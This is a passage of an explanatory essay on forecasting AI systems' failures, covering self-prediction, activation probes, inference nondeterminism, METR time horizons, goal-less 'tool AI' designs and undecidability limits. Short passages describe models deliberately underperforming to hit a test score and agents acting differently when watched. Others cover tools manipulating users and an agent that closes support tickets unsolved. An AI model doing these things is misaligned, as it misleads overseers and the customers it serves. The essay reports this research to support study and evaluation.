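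In the third experiment, models worked on 499 multi-step software repair tasks and forecast after every tool call whether they would succeed. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All ten model configurations were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which improved discrimination at first. But it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps discrimination was worse than at the start. Only four of the ten configurations discriminated clearly better after finishing than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

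People may not be much better than language models at forecasting their own success. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues in which language models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better, on tasks that included trivia questions and drawings.

The ability to predict its own failures would also make a misused AI system more dangerous. In a cyberattack, for example, a failed step can alert the defenders, and an agent could avoid steps it expected to fail. To hit a chosen score on a test by deliberately underperforming, a model also has to know which questions it could answer. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to score far enough below their target for testers to notice.

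### Reading a forecast from the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, may contain information about its chances that its stated confidence leaves out. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded activations at the end of each question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They then trained a probe, a very simple predictor of this form:

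p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and w is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of success. The researchers had each model answer maths and programming questions several times, marked the answers and fitted w to separate successes from failures.

The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B on three maths benchmarks. The model counts as right if the most common of its five answers is correct. The last three columns give AUROC. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, and the last column is for a predictor that uses only the words in the question.

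| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer, although the model itself became more accurate. This may be because more of the outcome then depends on the reasoning, which hasn't begun when the probe makes its forecast. The researchers favor a different explanation, that the information is still in the activations but in a form a linear probe can't read. The nonlinear probe's score of 0.76 at the high setting supports this explanation. But when they trained both probes to estimate how often the model would succeed on each question, the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one, so the evidence is mixed.

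Some of what the probes detect is also in the wording of the question. On programming problems, the probes scored 0.90 and 0.91 for two small Qwen coding models, while the predictor that used only the question's words scored about 0.85. The activations add some information, but less than a reader would infer from the probes' scores alone.

Imperfect forecasts can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among five model configurations, picking the one with the highest p̂ − λc, where p̂ is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, c is the configuration's cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the strongest configuration's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. However, each model needs its own probe, and outside customers can't build one for a model whose activations the developer keeps private. The researchers did not test whether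 a probe trained on maths works on programming.

### Signs of failure during the reasoning

Once the model starts to answer, its token probabilities provide more evidence. If several next tokens are almost equally likely, the model is uncertain at that point. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from such signals, using the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, then longer portions, and finally all of it. This method needs only the probabilities, which some companies provide to customers.

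In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set, some early portion of the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole did. The paper calls this committed failure, and its explanation is that the reasoning settles on a wrong path early and the later tokens add only noise. In the other nine, which the paper calls persistent uncertainty, the signals kept adding information, and the classifier performed at or near its best with the whole text.

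The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than it first appears. The researchers report that an early portion did better in all 14 cases of committed failure, but they had classified the cases that way because an early portion did better. The average advantage was also only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparing several answers to the same question detected failures far better than token signals from a single run. Thoria and colleagues ran three models 15 times each on 198 difficult science questions and measured how often the answers agreed. On a measure where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores the failure rate, agreement scored about 0.78 and the token signals about 0.42. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, too little to rule out chance with so few questions. Measuring agreement this way takes 15 runs per question, and it gives no warning when a model makes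 the same mistake every time.

### Does a model know itself better than outsiders do?

Users and developers also ask models how they would behave, for example whether they would give in to pressure. In *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. They interpreted the results as evidence that models have access to information about their own behavior that outsiders lack.

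A model could predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave, so Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed comparisons to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They tested 12 model configurations from six companies on nine sets of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. Within each set they measured how often the behaviour occurred under different conditions, such as different school subjects, and asked for predictions of those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The last column covers the one set that measures success at tasks.

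| Basis of the prediction | All nine sets | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
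| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself. Each model's predictions also fitted other models almost as well as they fitted the model that made them, with correlations of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for the model itself. Asking about the model itself changed the answers mostly by making them more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. They also predicted higher task success for themselves, which fits the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found.

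A model's predictions about itself would be most useful for behaviour that varies from model to model. For task success, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model, because the same subjects are hard for nearly all of them. Other models' results are therefore an excellent guide to a new model's weak subjects, though not necessarily to which individual questions it will get wrong. For agents that have to follow a company's policies, about 97% of the variation is specific to the model. Other models' results didn't help predict this behaviour (a correlation of −0.09), and the model's own predictions were only slightly better (0.11).

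These results only partly contradict the earlier claim, because Binder and colleagues studied predictions about single responses, while Blandfort and Pawar studied rates across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on the models' own responses to single prompts, the models got better at predicting such responses, but not at predicting broader behaviour. Fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly matched how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

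Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not clearly describe themselves more accurately than smaller models. Their accuracy was only 0.02 higher, and the margin of error on that difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so they may still be modestly better.

### Which predictor to use

In the few direct comparisons, measured results predicted performance better than human intuition or a model's predictions about itself. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes outperformed human difficulty scores, and in Blandfort and Pawar's study, forecasts based on other models' results were better than self-prediction. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues in which trained assessors outperformed the systems' own confidence on more than 100 tasks.

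| Predictor | What it needs | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Some experience of the system | Narrow jobs with a long record of results | Generalises from a few answers as if they came from a person |
| Trained assessor | Marked results on thousands of tasks | Tasks like those in its training data | Less accurate on new kinds of task |
| Other models' results | Marked results from similar models | Finding a new model's weak subjects | Little use where models differ |
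| System's own forecast | Only a question to the system | Cheap ranking of tasks by risk | Overconfident |
| Activation probe | Access to the model's activations, and marked results | Choosing between models before they answer | Needs retraining for each model, and may weaken with longer reasoning |
| Agreement between runs | Several attempts at the task | Checking an answer before using it | Cost, and mistakes that recur in every run |

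Customers of a closed model can't use activation probes, but they can record its results and train a small assessor on them. For work unlike that in the record, predictions based on ADeLe's demand ratings have been more accurate than those based on the text alone. But no predictor in these studies is accurate enough to replace checking the output when a single failure would be serious.

Assessors also become outdated whenever the developer changes the model. Retraining ADeLe's random forest takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama model. Collecting new results is the larger burden, because the updated system has to answer the test questions again. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest reducing it by training a single assessor on many models at once, so that it needs fewer results from each new one.

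## Why does the same system behave differently from one attempt to the next?

If a request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the cause may be a random draw inside the software, the load on the company's servers, an earlier message in the conversation, or a change to the model or to another program that the system interacts with. Often the user has also changed the wording of the request in a way they thought was irrelevant.

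### Random sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / τ) / the sum, over all tokens j, of e^(z_j / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 88% and 12% at 0.2.

One draw may not matter much, but an answer contains hundreds. Suppose the most likely token has a 90% chance of being picked at 20 points in an answer and is certain everywhere else. The software will pick the most likely token at all 20 points only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Each token becomes part of the text the model continues, so an unusual choice changes the probabilities of everything after it. An answer that continues with "however" instead of "therefore" may reach the opposite conclusion.

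The random numbers come from an algorithm with a starting value called a seed. Fixing the seed produces the same random numbers each time, and setting the temperature to zero removes the need for them. Either setting should make a model's output repeatable, but on ordinary servers the output can still vary.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order of the additions. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

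Many engineers blamed this variation on the graphics processors that run language models. These processors split work among many cores, and if the cores finish in a different order each time, the numbers might be added in a different order too, which can change how the result is rounded. Horace He and colleagues found that this wasn't the cause. When they repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last digit.

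The cause they identified is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number in each group varies with demand. When the group is large, each core can add the numbers for its own share of the requests. When the group is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the scores. The server would give the same answers if the same group of requests came in again, but users can't see or control what other people send.

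Such tiny differences matter only where two tokens have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City". Both are true, so the experiment shows how often the text varied, not how often the model was wrong.

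The team then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, and all thousand answers came out the same. This made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a thousand requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The results may still change with a different processor or a new version of the software.

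This is one likely reason the agents that Rabanser and colleagues ran at temperature zero still varied between runs. Another is that agents on GAIA used the live web.

### Wording, history, updates and other agents

The software turns a request into tokens and each token into a list of numbers. "Cancel my flight" and "pls cancel the flight" produce different numbers, so the model calculates different scores from the start. Training makes its responses to many such pairs similar, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they will be the same. Changing the layout of a request also changes the scores. Like rounding errors, these changes matter most when two continuations have nearly equal scores, but a new word usually moves the scores much further. The agent that lost about a third of its accuracy to paraphrases in Rabanser and colleagues' tests probably had such near-ties on many tasks, though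 the study didn't check this.

A chatbot may answer the same question differently later in a conversation because its software typically gives the model the whole conversation so far for each reply. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, demonstrated the effect of earlier messages with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Whether the model gave acceptable answers to questions about vaccines or self-harm depended on what the user had already asked about the shape of the Earth.

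The two physicists also claim they can predict when a conversation will turn bad. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* (2026) reported on their study in the journal *Patterns* in October. The formula in their February preprint represents the conversation, a good answer and a bad answer as lists of numbers. It uses how closely these lists align to calculate how many good tokens the model will produce before the first bad one.

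The evidence is too limited to support an early warning for the chatbots most people use. The preprint tests six models, each hundreds of times smaller than a large modern one, on 18 combinations of model and prompt. The formula got 16 right, but always guessing that the answer would turn bad immediately would have got 13 right. Johnson and Huo report a very low probability that their result is due to chance, but that figure is what a comparison with coin-flipping would give. A method that was right 72% of the time, like the simple guess, would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time. For ChatGPT, whose internal numbers they couldn't access, they argue only that another group's findings fit the formula.

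A company can also change a system without changing its name. It may replace the model, edit the hidden instructions that come before every conversation or adjust a filter, and it may not tell customers. Even a model that anyone can download and run may behave differently on different companies' servers. Before testing such a model, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has to find a provider with "stable, correct inference" (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

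Other agents add variation that no single company controls. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price. If the supplier's agent words its first offer differently, the purchasing agent may make a different counter-offer, and the two may settle on a different price or fail to agree. This can happen even if the purchasing agent is deterministic, because it responds to a different message. People, live websites and shared files have the same effect.

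### How small differences grow over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, for example by running a program and reading the error message. But they also build on mistakes they haven't noticed, and a seemingly harmless difference at the start can lead one run to a plan that works and another to one that fails.

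METR measures the ability of AI agents by their time horizon. It times skilled people on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and has each agent attempt the same tasks several times. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed in half its attempts. Human working time is used here as a measure of difficulty, and agents usually take much less time than people.

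The philosopher Toby Ord turned the idea of accumulating errors into a simple model of these results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t / T)

T is the 50% horizon. Setting the right-hand side to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is T × log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.32T.

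METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit Ord's model. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* (2025) gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's highest published figure at the time. Ord's model would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

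### Differences between tasks, or chance within a task?

One explanation for the gap is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose the agent has a half-life of only 20 minutes on 30% of tasks, the hard ones, and ten hours on the other 70%. On tasks that take a person 27 minutes, it will succeed on 39% of the hard ones and 97% of the rest, or 80% overall. On tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, it will fail nearly all the hard ones and succeed on 72% of the rest, or 50% overall. This mixture reproduces both of METR's figures, even though the agent's chance of failure per minute is constant on each kind of task.

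The distinction matters for the same reason it did with the two assistants that were each right 70% of the time. Someone who could recognise the kind of task a system tends to fail on would know which jobs to withhold, but no one can tell in advance which attempts will fail by chance.

METR has published direct evidence on this for another model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of them. So at this length, success depends mostly on which task the agent has, and less on luck.

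A forecaster who knows only that the agent succeeds about half the time would get a Brier score of 0.25. One who knew which third each task belonged to would score about 0.08, if the agent solves the mixed tasks half the time. The 0.08 is a best case, because six runs are too few to distinguish a task that the agent always solves from one that it solves 95% of the time.

Ord has since withdrawn the constant-failure model. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. In the same notation it is:

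P(success) = 2^(−(t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute is lower on longer tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord reports that Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which closes most of the gap with the measured 27 minutes. A k of about 0.48 would close the rest, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other models, which puzzles Ord.

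A low k has at least two possible causes. An agent that gets through the early part of a task may then become less likely to fail, which is how Hamilton explains it. Or the tasks may be a mixture, as in the example above, which also produces a curve of this shape. We can't tell which from METR's scores, because they record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The GPT-5 results suggest that the mixture is at least a large part of the explanation.

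### How far to trust the 27 minutes

Part of the gap may come from METR's curve-fitting. METR reads the 80% horizon off a smooth curve fitted to all the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it a great deal. Flattening lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. The 27-minute figure also predates March 2026, when METR corrected a mathematical mistake that had flattened the curves further.

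The corrected figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, still show a gap between the predicted and measured 80% horizons. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, so Ord's first model would predict an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR estimated about 1 hour 10 minutes. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Ord's model would then predict 2 hours 54 minutes, so most of the gap disappeared. Occasional failures on easy tasks seem to cause much of the gap. These failures are real, and they are hard to anticipate because nothing about the tasks suggests difficulty.

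Errors in the task lengths also lower the 80% figure. METR estimates that one person's time on a task may easily be off by a factor of three, and that correcting for such errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each model its own. The unusually flat curve for Opus 4.5 that puzzled Ord may therefore be partly noise.

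The ranges around these numbers are very wide. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the lower end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes even if the failure rate were constant. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes a METR researcher's warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

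A separate reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), casts doubt on task length as a guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. It used results from 26 systems on 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for them. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5. If success is about as likely on a 5-minute task as on a 25-minute one, a small change in the success rate can move the 80% horizon a long way. Something other than length must explain why agents fail some of these tasks and pass others.

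METR's latest results appear in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, which suggests that the models failed because of the kind of task rather than bad luck on a particular run.

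None of these analyses can establish how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What engineering can remove

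Companies can remove sampling and numerical variation if they accept slower service, and customers can partly control some of the other sources of variation. They can send every request in a fixed template, start a new conversation for each job and use a dated version of the model where the supplier offers one. They can't control the people, websites and outside agents that their systems will encounter. Developers can replace these with recordings in a test, but the recordings won't include anything new that the system encounters later.

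Removing randomness doesn't by itself make failures foreseeable. Suppose an assistant fails at random on 30% of requests, and its developer then makes it fully deterministic. One trial now shows whether that exact request will succeed, but adding a comma may change the outcome. For a request nobody has tried, the best available forecast is still a 70% chance of success.

Users would also lose the warning they get when repeated runs disagree, unless they varied the wording or the seed on purpose.

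Repeatability is most useful after a failure, because an engineer with a full record of the system's inputs can replay the failure exactly, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away.

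## Are systems without goals easier to anticipate than agents?

Removing random variation makes an agent's behavior repeatable, but the agent can still pursue its goal in ways nobody expected. Some researchers therefore want powerful AI systems to have no goals at all. There is also a good argument that goals make systems easier to anticipate, because people predict each other largely by knowing what the other person wants.

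### The argument for removing goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a spam filter that only estimates how likely each email is to be junk has no such preference.

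That filter's score for an email depends only on the email, so anyone forecasting the score can ignore everything else. By contrast, an agent whose goal is to keep an inbox free of junk may plan ahead, doing something today for the sake of a result next week. Its action today makes sense only to someone who knows the plan.

The filter only produces a score, so it also doesn't look for new ways to reach a goal. The agent searches through all the actions available to it, and it may find that closing the email account stops junk mail permanently. Bengio and colleagues compare this problem to the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes. A more capable agent can find more loopholes that its designers didn't think of.

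A spam filter without goals has no reason to act differently when it is being watched. An agent that expects its developers to replace it for deleting genuine mail might delete less of it during testing and more afterwards. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can therefore distort the agent's test results but not the filter's.

If these premises hold, a system without goals has a narrower range of behaviour than an equally capable agent, and its test results are a better guide to its behaviour in use. But it doesn't follow that anyone can foresee its errors. A spam filter may junk a wedding invitation for reasons nobody could have guessed. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' tests, the models only answered multiple-choice questions, which leaves little room for plans or loopholes, yet most predictors of their mistakes did little better than chance.

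### Tools and their critics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI without goals in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of powerful AI. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits Karnofsky with the term "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. According to the passage reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the software has no "utility" it seeks to maximise. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also questioned the common practice of modelling advanced AI as a rational agent.

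Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways a system that only answers questions could still cause trouble. Its answers might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions. The system might also simplify or control the world so that questions about it become easier to answer. People can also misuse a tool that is itself safe.

The danger of manipulation arises mainly when training has favoured systems whose answers turn out well over time. Such a system has a goal, even if its makers call it a tool. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since making the world more predictable would be a good strategy for it. This criticism therefore shows that a system that only answers questions may have a goal, not that systems without goals are hard to anticipate.

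A user can also turn a tool into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query the tool for what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and feed the result back. The model hasn't changed, but a forecast based on its behaviour as a tool no longer covers what the whole system will do.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' proposal, Scientist AI, is the most developed current design for a capable system without goals. It has two parts. The world model produces theories that could explain the available data. The inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory between queries, so the same query should always get the same result. The data and the system's starting assumptions also determine a single correct probability for each query, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for the effects it would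 have.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal version. Their predictor tries to match

P_n = P_0( · | D_n )

where P_0 is a set of initial probabilities, D_n is a fixed set of n training examples, and P_n is what the probabilities should become in the light of those examples. The training data mark most texts as claims that somebody made. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the predictor has to work out how likely it is that the bridge really is safe. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without imitating it.

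Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a prediction for what happens after anyone acts on it. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not teach it to favor one effect over another.

The main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. To be dangerous in the paper's sense, a predictor would typically have to underestimate a harm in a coordinated way across many queries, so that a harmful plan passes a safety check each time. The limit is:

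P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If all possible predictors were grouped, before any training, by how well they fit the training objective, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the factor by which training may increase that share. For illustration, if R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The argument that both quantities are small is plausible, but it does not measure them. The paper also gives requirements for converting texts into labelled claims, but no algorithm for doing it.

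Even if the limit holds, it covers only failures that come from the predictor's own hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as misuse, malicious queries and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Most of the failures that users of a question-answering system would encounter are probably honest mistakes. Even with well-calibrated probabilities, users wouldn't necessarily know which answers are wrong.

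A system without goals can also face a choice between two correct answers. Suppose it publishes a forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5% risk, customers stay calm and the risk is 5%, but if it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the risk is 90%. Both answers are accurate, so an outsider can't tell which one the system will give just from knowing that it is accurate. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The 2026 paper surrounds the predictor with ordinary program code, which chooses between such answers by explicit rules that people can inspect in advance.

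The more immediate use for Scientist AI is to supervise agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which an agent proposes a software patch and the predictor estimates the likely consequences before anyone installs it. The paper treats this supervision as one component to combine with independent checks and operational controls.

### Predicting a chess computer

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper recommends anticipating an AI agent's deception by imagining oneself in its position and working out the best course of action for some plausible set of goals. This method works only on a system that behaves as if it has goals.

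Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. The player could in principle work it out from the computer's electrical state and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. The player could instead take the design stance, working through the program's instructions and assuming that the machine carries them out properly. Dennett noted that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this.

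That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make the best move it can. If its queen is under attack and has one safe square, it will probably move the queen there. The player can make this forecast in a few seconds without knowing anything about the program or the electronics. For Dennett, the forecast doesn't depend on whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, as long as treating it as if it does gives good predictions. People use the same method on animals, for example to predict which way a mouse will go when it is between a cat and a piece of cheese.

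However, the stances differ in which failures they can reveal. Someone using the design stance assumes that nothing breaks, and someone using the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. Dennett therefore calls intentional predictions "very precarious" and holds that we can predict a malfunction, such as a computer that won't work because it is full of floodwater, only from the physical stance. The intentional stance is more useful for predicting competent behaviour than mistakes, because a player who always expects the best move will never predict a blunder.

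Dennett also says that when someone keeps defying rational expectations, people stop asking what would be sensible and rely on patterns in how that person has responded before. Trained assessors do much the same with AI systems. They need thousands of marked results, while the intentional stance requires only a goal, but they can learn that a model fails on long tables.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

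If we know a process's goal, we can sometimes predict its outcome without being able to predict any of its steps. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win, but not which moves he will make, because anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play as well as Kasparov.

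His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction he has no idea whether the car will go left, right or straight. With three choices at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Yet he can predict beforehand that they will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in a different part of the city.

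Yudkowsky needs very little information to make the forecast, but he must be right that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. Current AI agents often lack the ability to achieve their goals. When an agent has an even chance of completing a task, someone who knows its goal can still predict the outcome with only 50% accuracy.

Being wrong about the goal is worse, because it can lead people to make confident forecasts that fail. Suppose a customer service agent has learned to close support tickets rather than to solve customers' problems. In testing, the simulated customers don't let a ticket close until someone has solved the problem, so both goals lead to the same behaviour. Real customers sometimes give up, and then the agent closes the ticket with the problem unsolved. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. More tests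 like these wouldn't have revealed it, because the two goals never conflict in them.

Systems without goals can have predictable endings too. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a pinball machine, in which the ball bounces unpredictably but always ends up at the bottom. The commenter points out that this ending can be predicted from the chances of the ball going left or right at each point. An observer can't predict Kasparov's win in the same way from the chances of each move, and needs to know that he chooses his moves in order to win.

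### A simple system with no known shortcut

Even a very simple system may be hard to forecast if it has no goal or fixed end point. Langton's ant, a program that the computer scientist Christopher Langton described in 1986, moves around an endless grid of squares that all start white. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one step. These rules describe the ant completely, and it has no goals, randomness or hidden parts.

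For about 10,000 steps, the ant leaves an irregular, shifting pattern of black squares. It then repeats a 104-step cycle forever, moving two squares diagonally with each cycle. Once the cycle has begun, anyone can work out where the ant will be a million steps later without simulating every step. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the irregular part, and the two rules give no obvious hint that the cycle is coming. Researchers believe that the ant eventually falls into this cycle from any starting pattern with a finite number of black squares, but they have not proved it.

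The irregular part looks like a case of Wolfram's computational irreducibility, but the only evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. The evidence is stronger for Rule 110, another system with no goals. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. A large shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up every possible computer program, which computing theory shows is impossible.

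So a system without goals isn't necessarily easy to predict without running it, though a laptop can simulate the first 10,000 steps of Langton's ant in a fraction of a second.

### What undecidability does and doesn't imply

Rice's theorem rules out a universal method for deciding whether programs will show a given behaviour, if some programs show that behaviour and others don't. This is a harder task than predicting a program's next million steps.

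An example shows why no such method can exist. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever send an email. For any program X, they could write a new program that runs X with its email access blocked, then sends an email once X finishes. The new program would send an email if and only if X finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

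It follows that no company can build a universal safety checker that always gives a correct answer for every possible AI program. Any real checker will sometimes be wrong or fail to reach a verdict. This is a real limit on what regulators could ask of such a checker, but it leaves room for probabilistic forecasts, and it is narrower than people often assume in other ways too:

- **One system is not every system.** A particular program may be easy to analyse. If a program can output only a number between 0 and 1, it will certainly never send an email.
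- **Fixed limits make questions answerable in principle.** A language model with a maximum length for its input and output can produce only finitely many responses, so someone could theoretically try every request. In practice this is impossible. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different requests of 100 tokens. The obstacle is cost, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

- **Goals make no difference.** The theorem applies to programs with and without goals, so it can't show that either kind is easier to anticipate.

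An agent that can write and run new programs with no limit on time or memory comes closer to the theorem's conditions, but a developer can still limit its running time by stopping every task after an hour.

### Yampolskiy's argument about superintelligence

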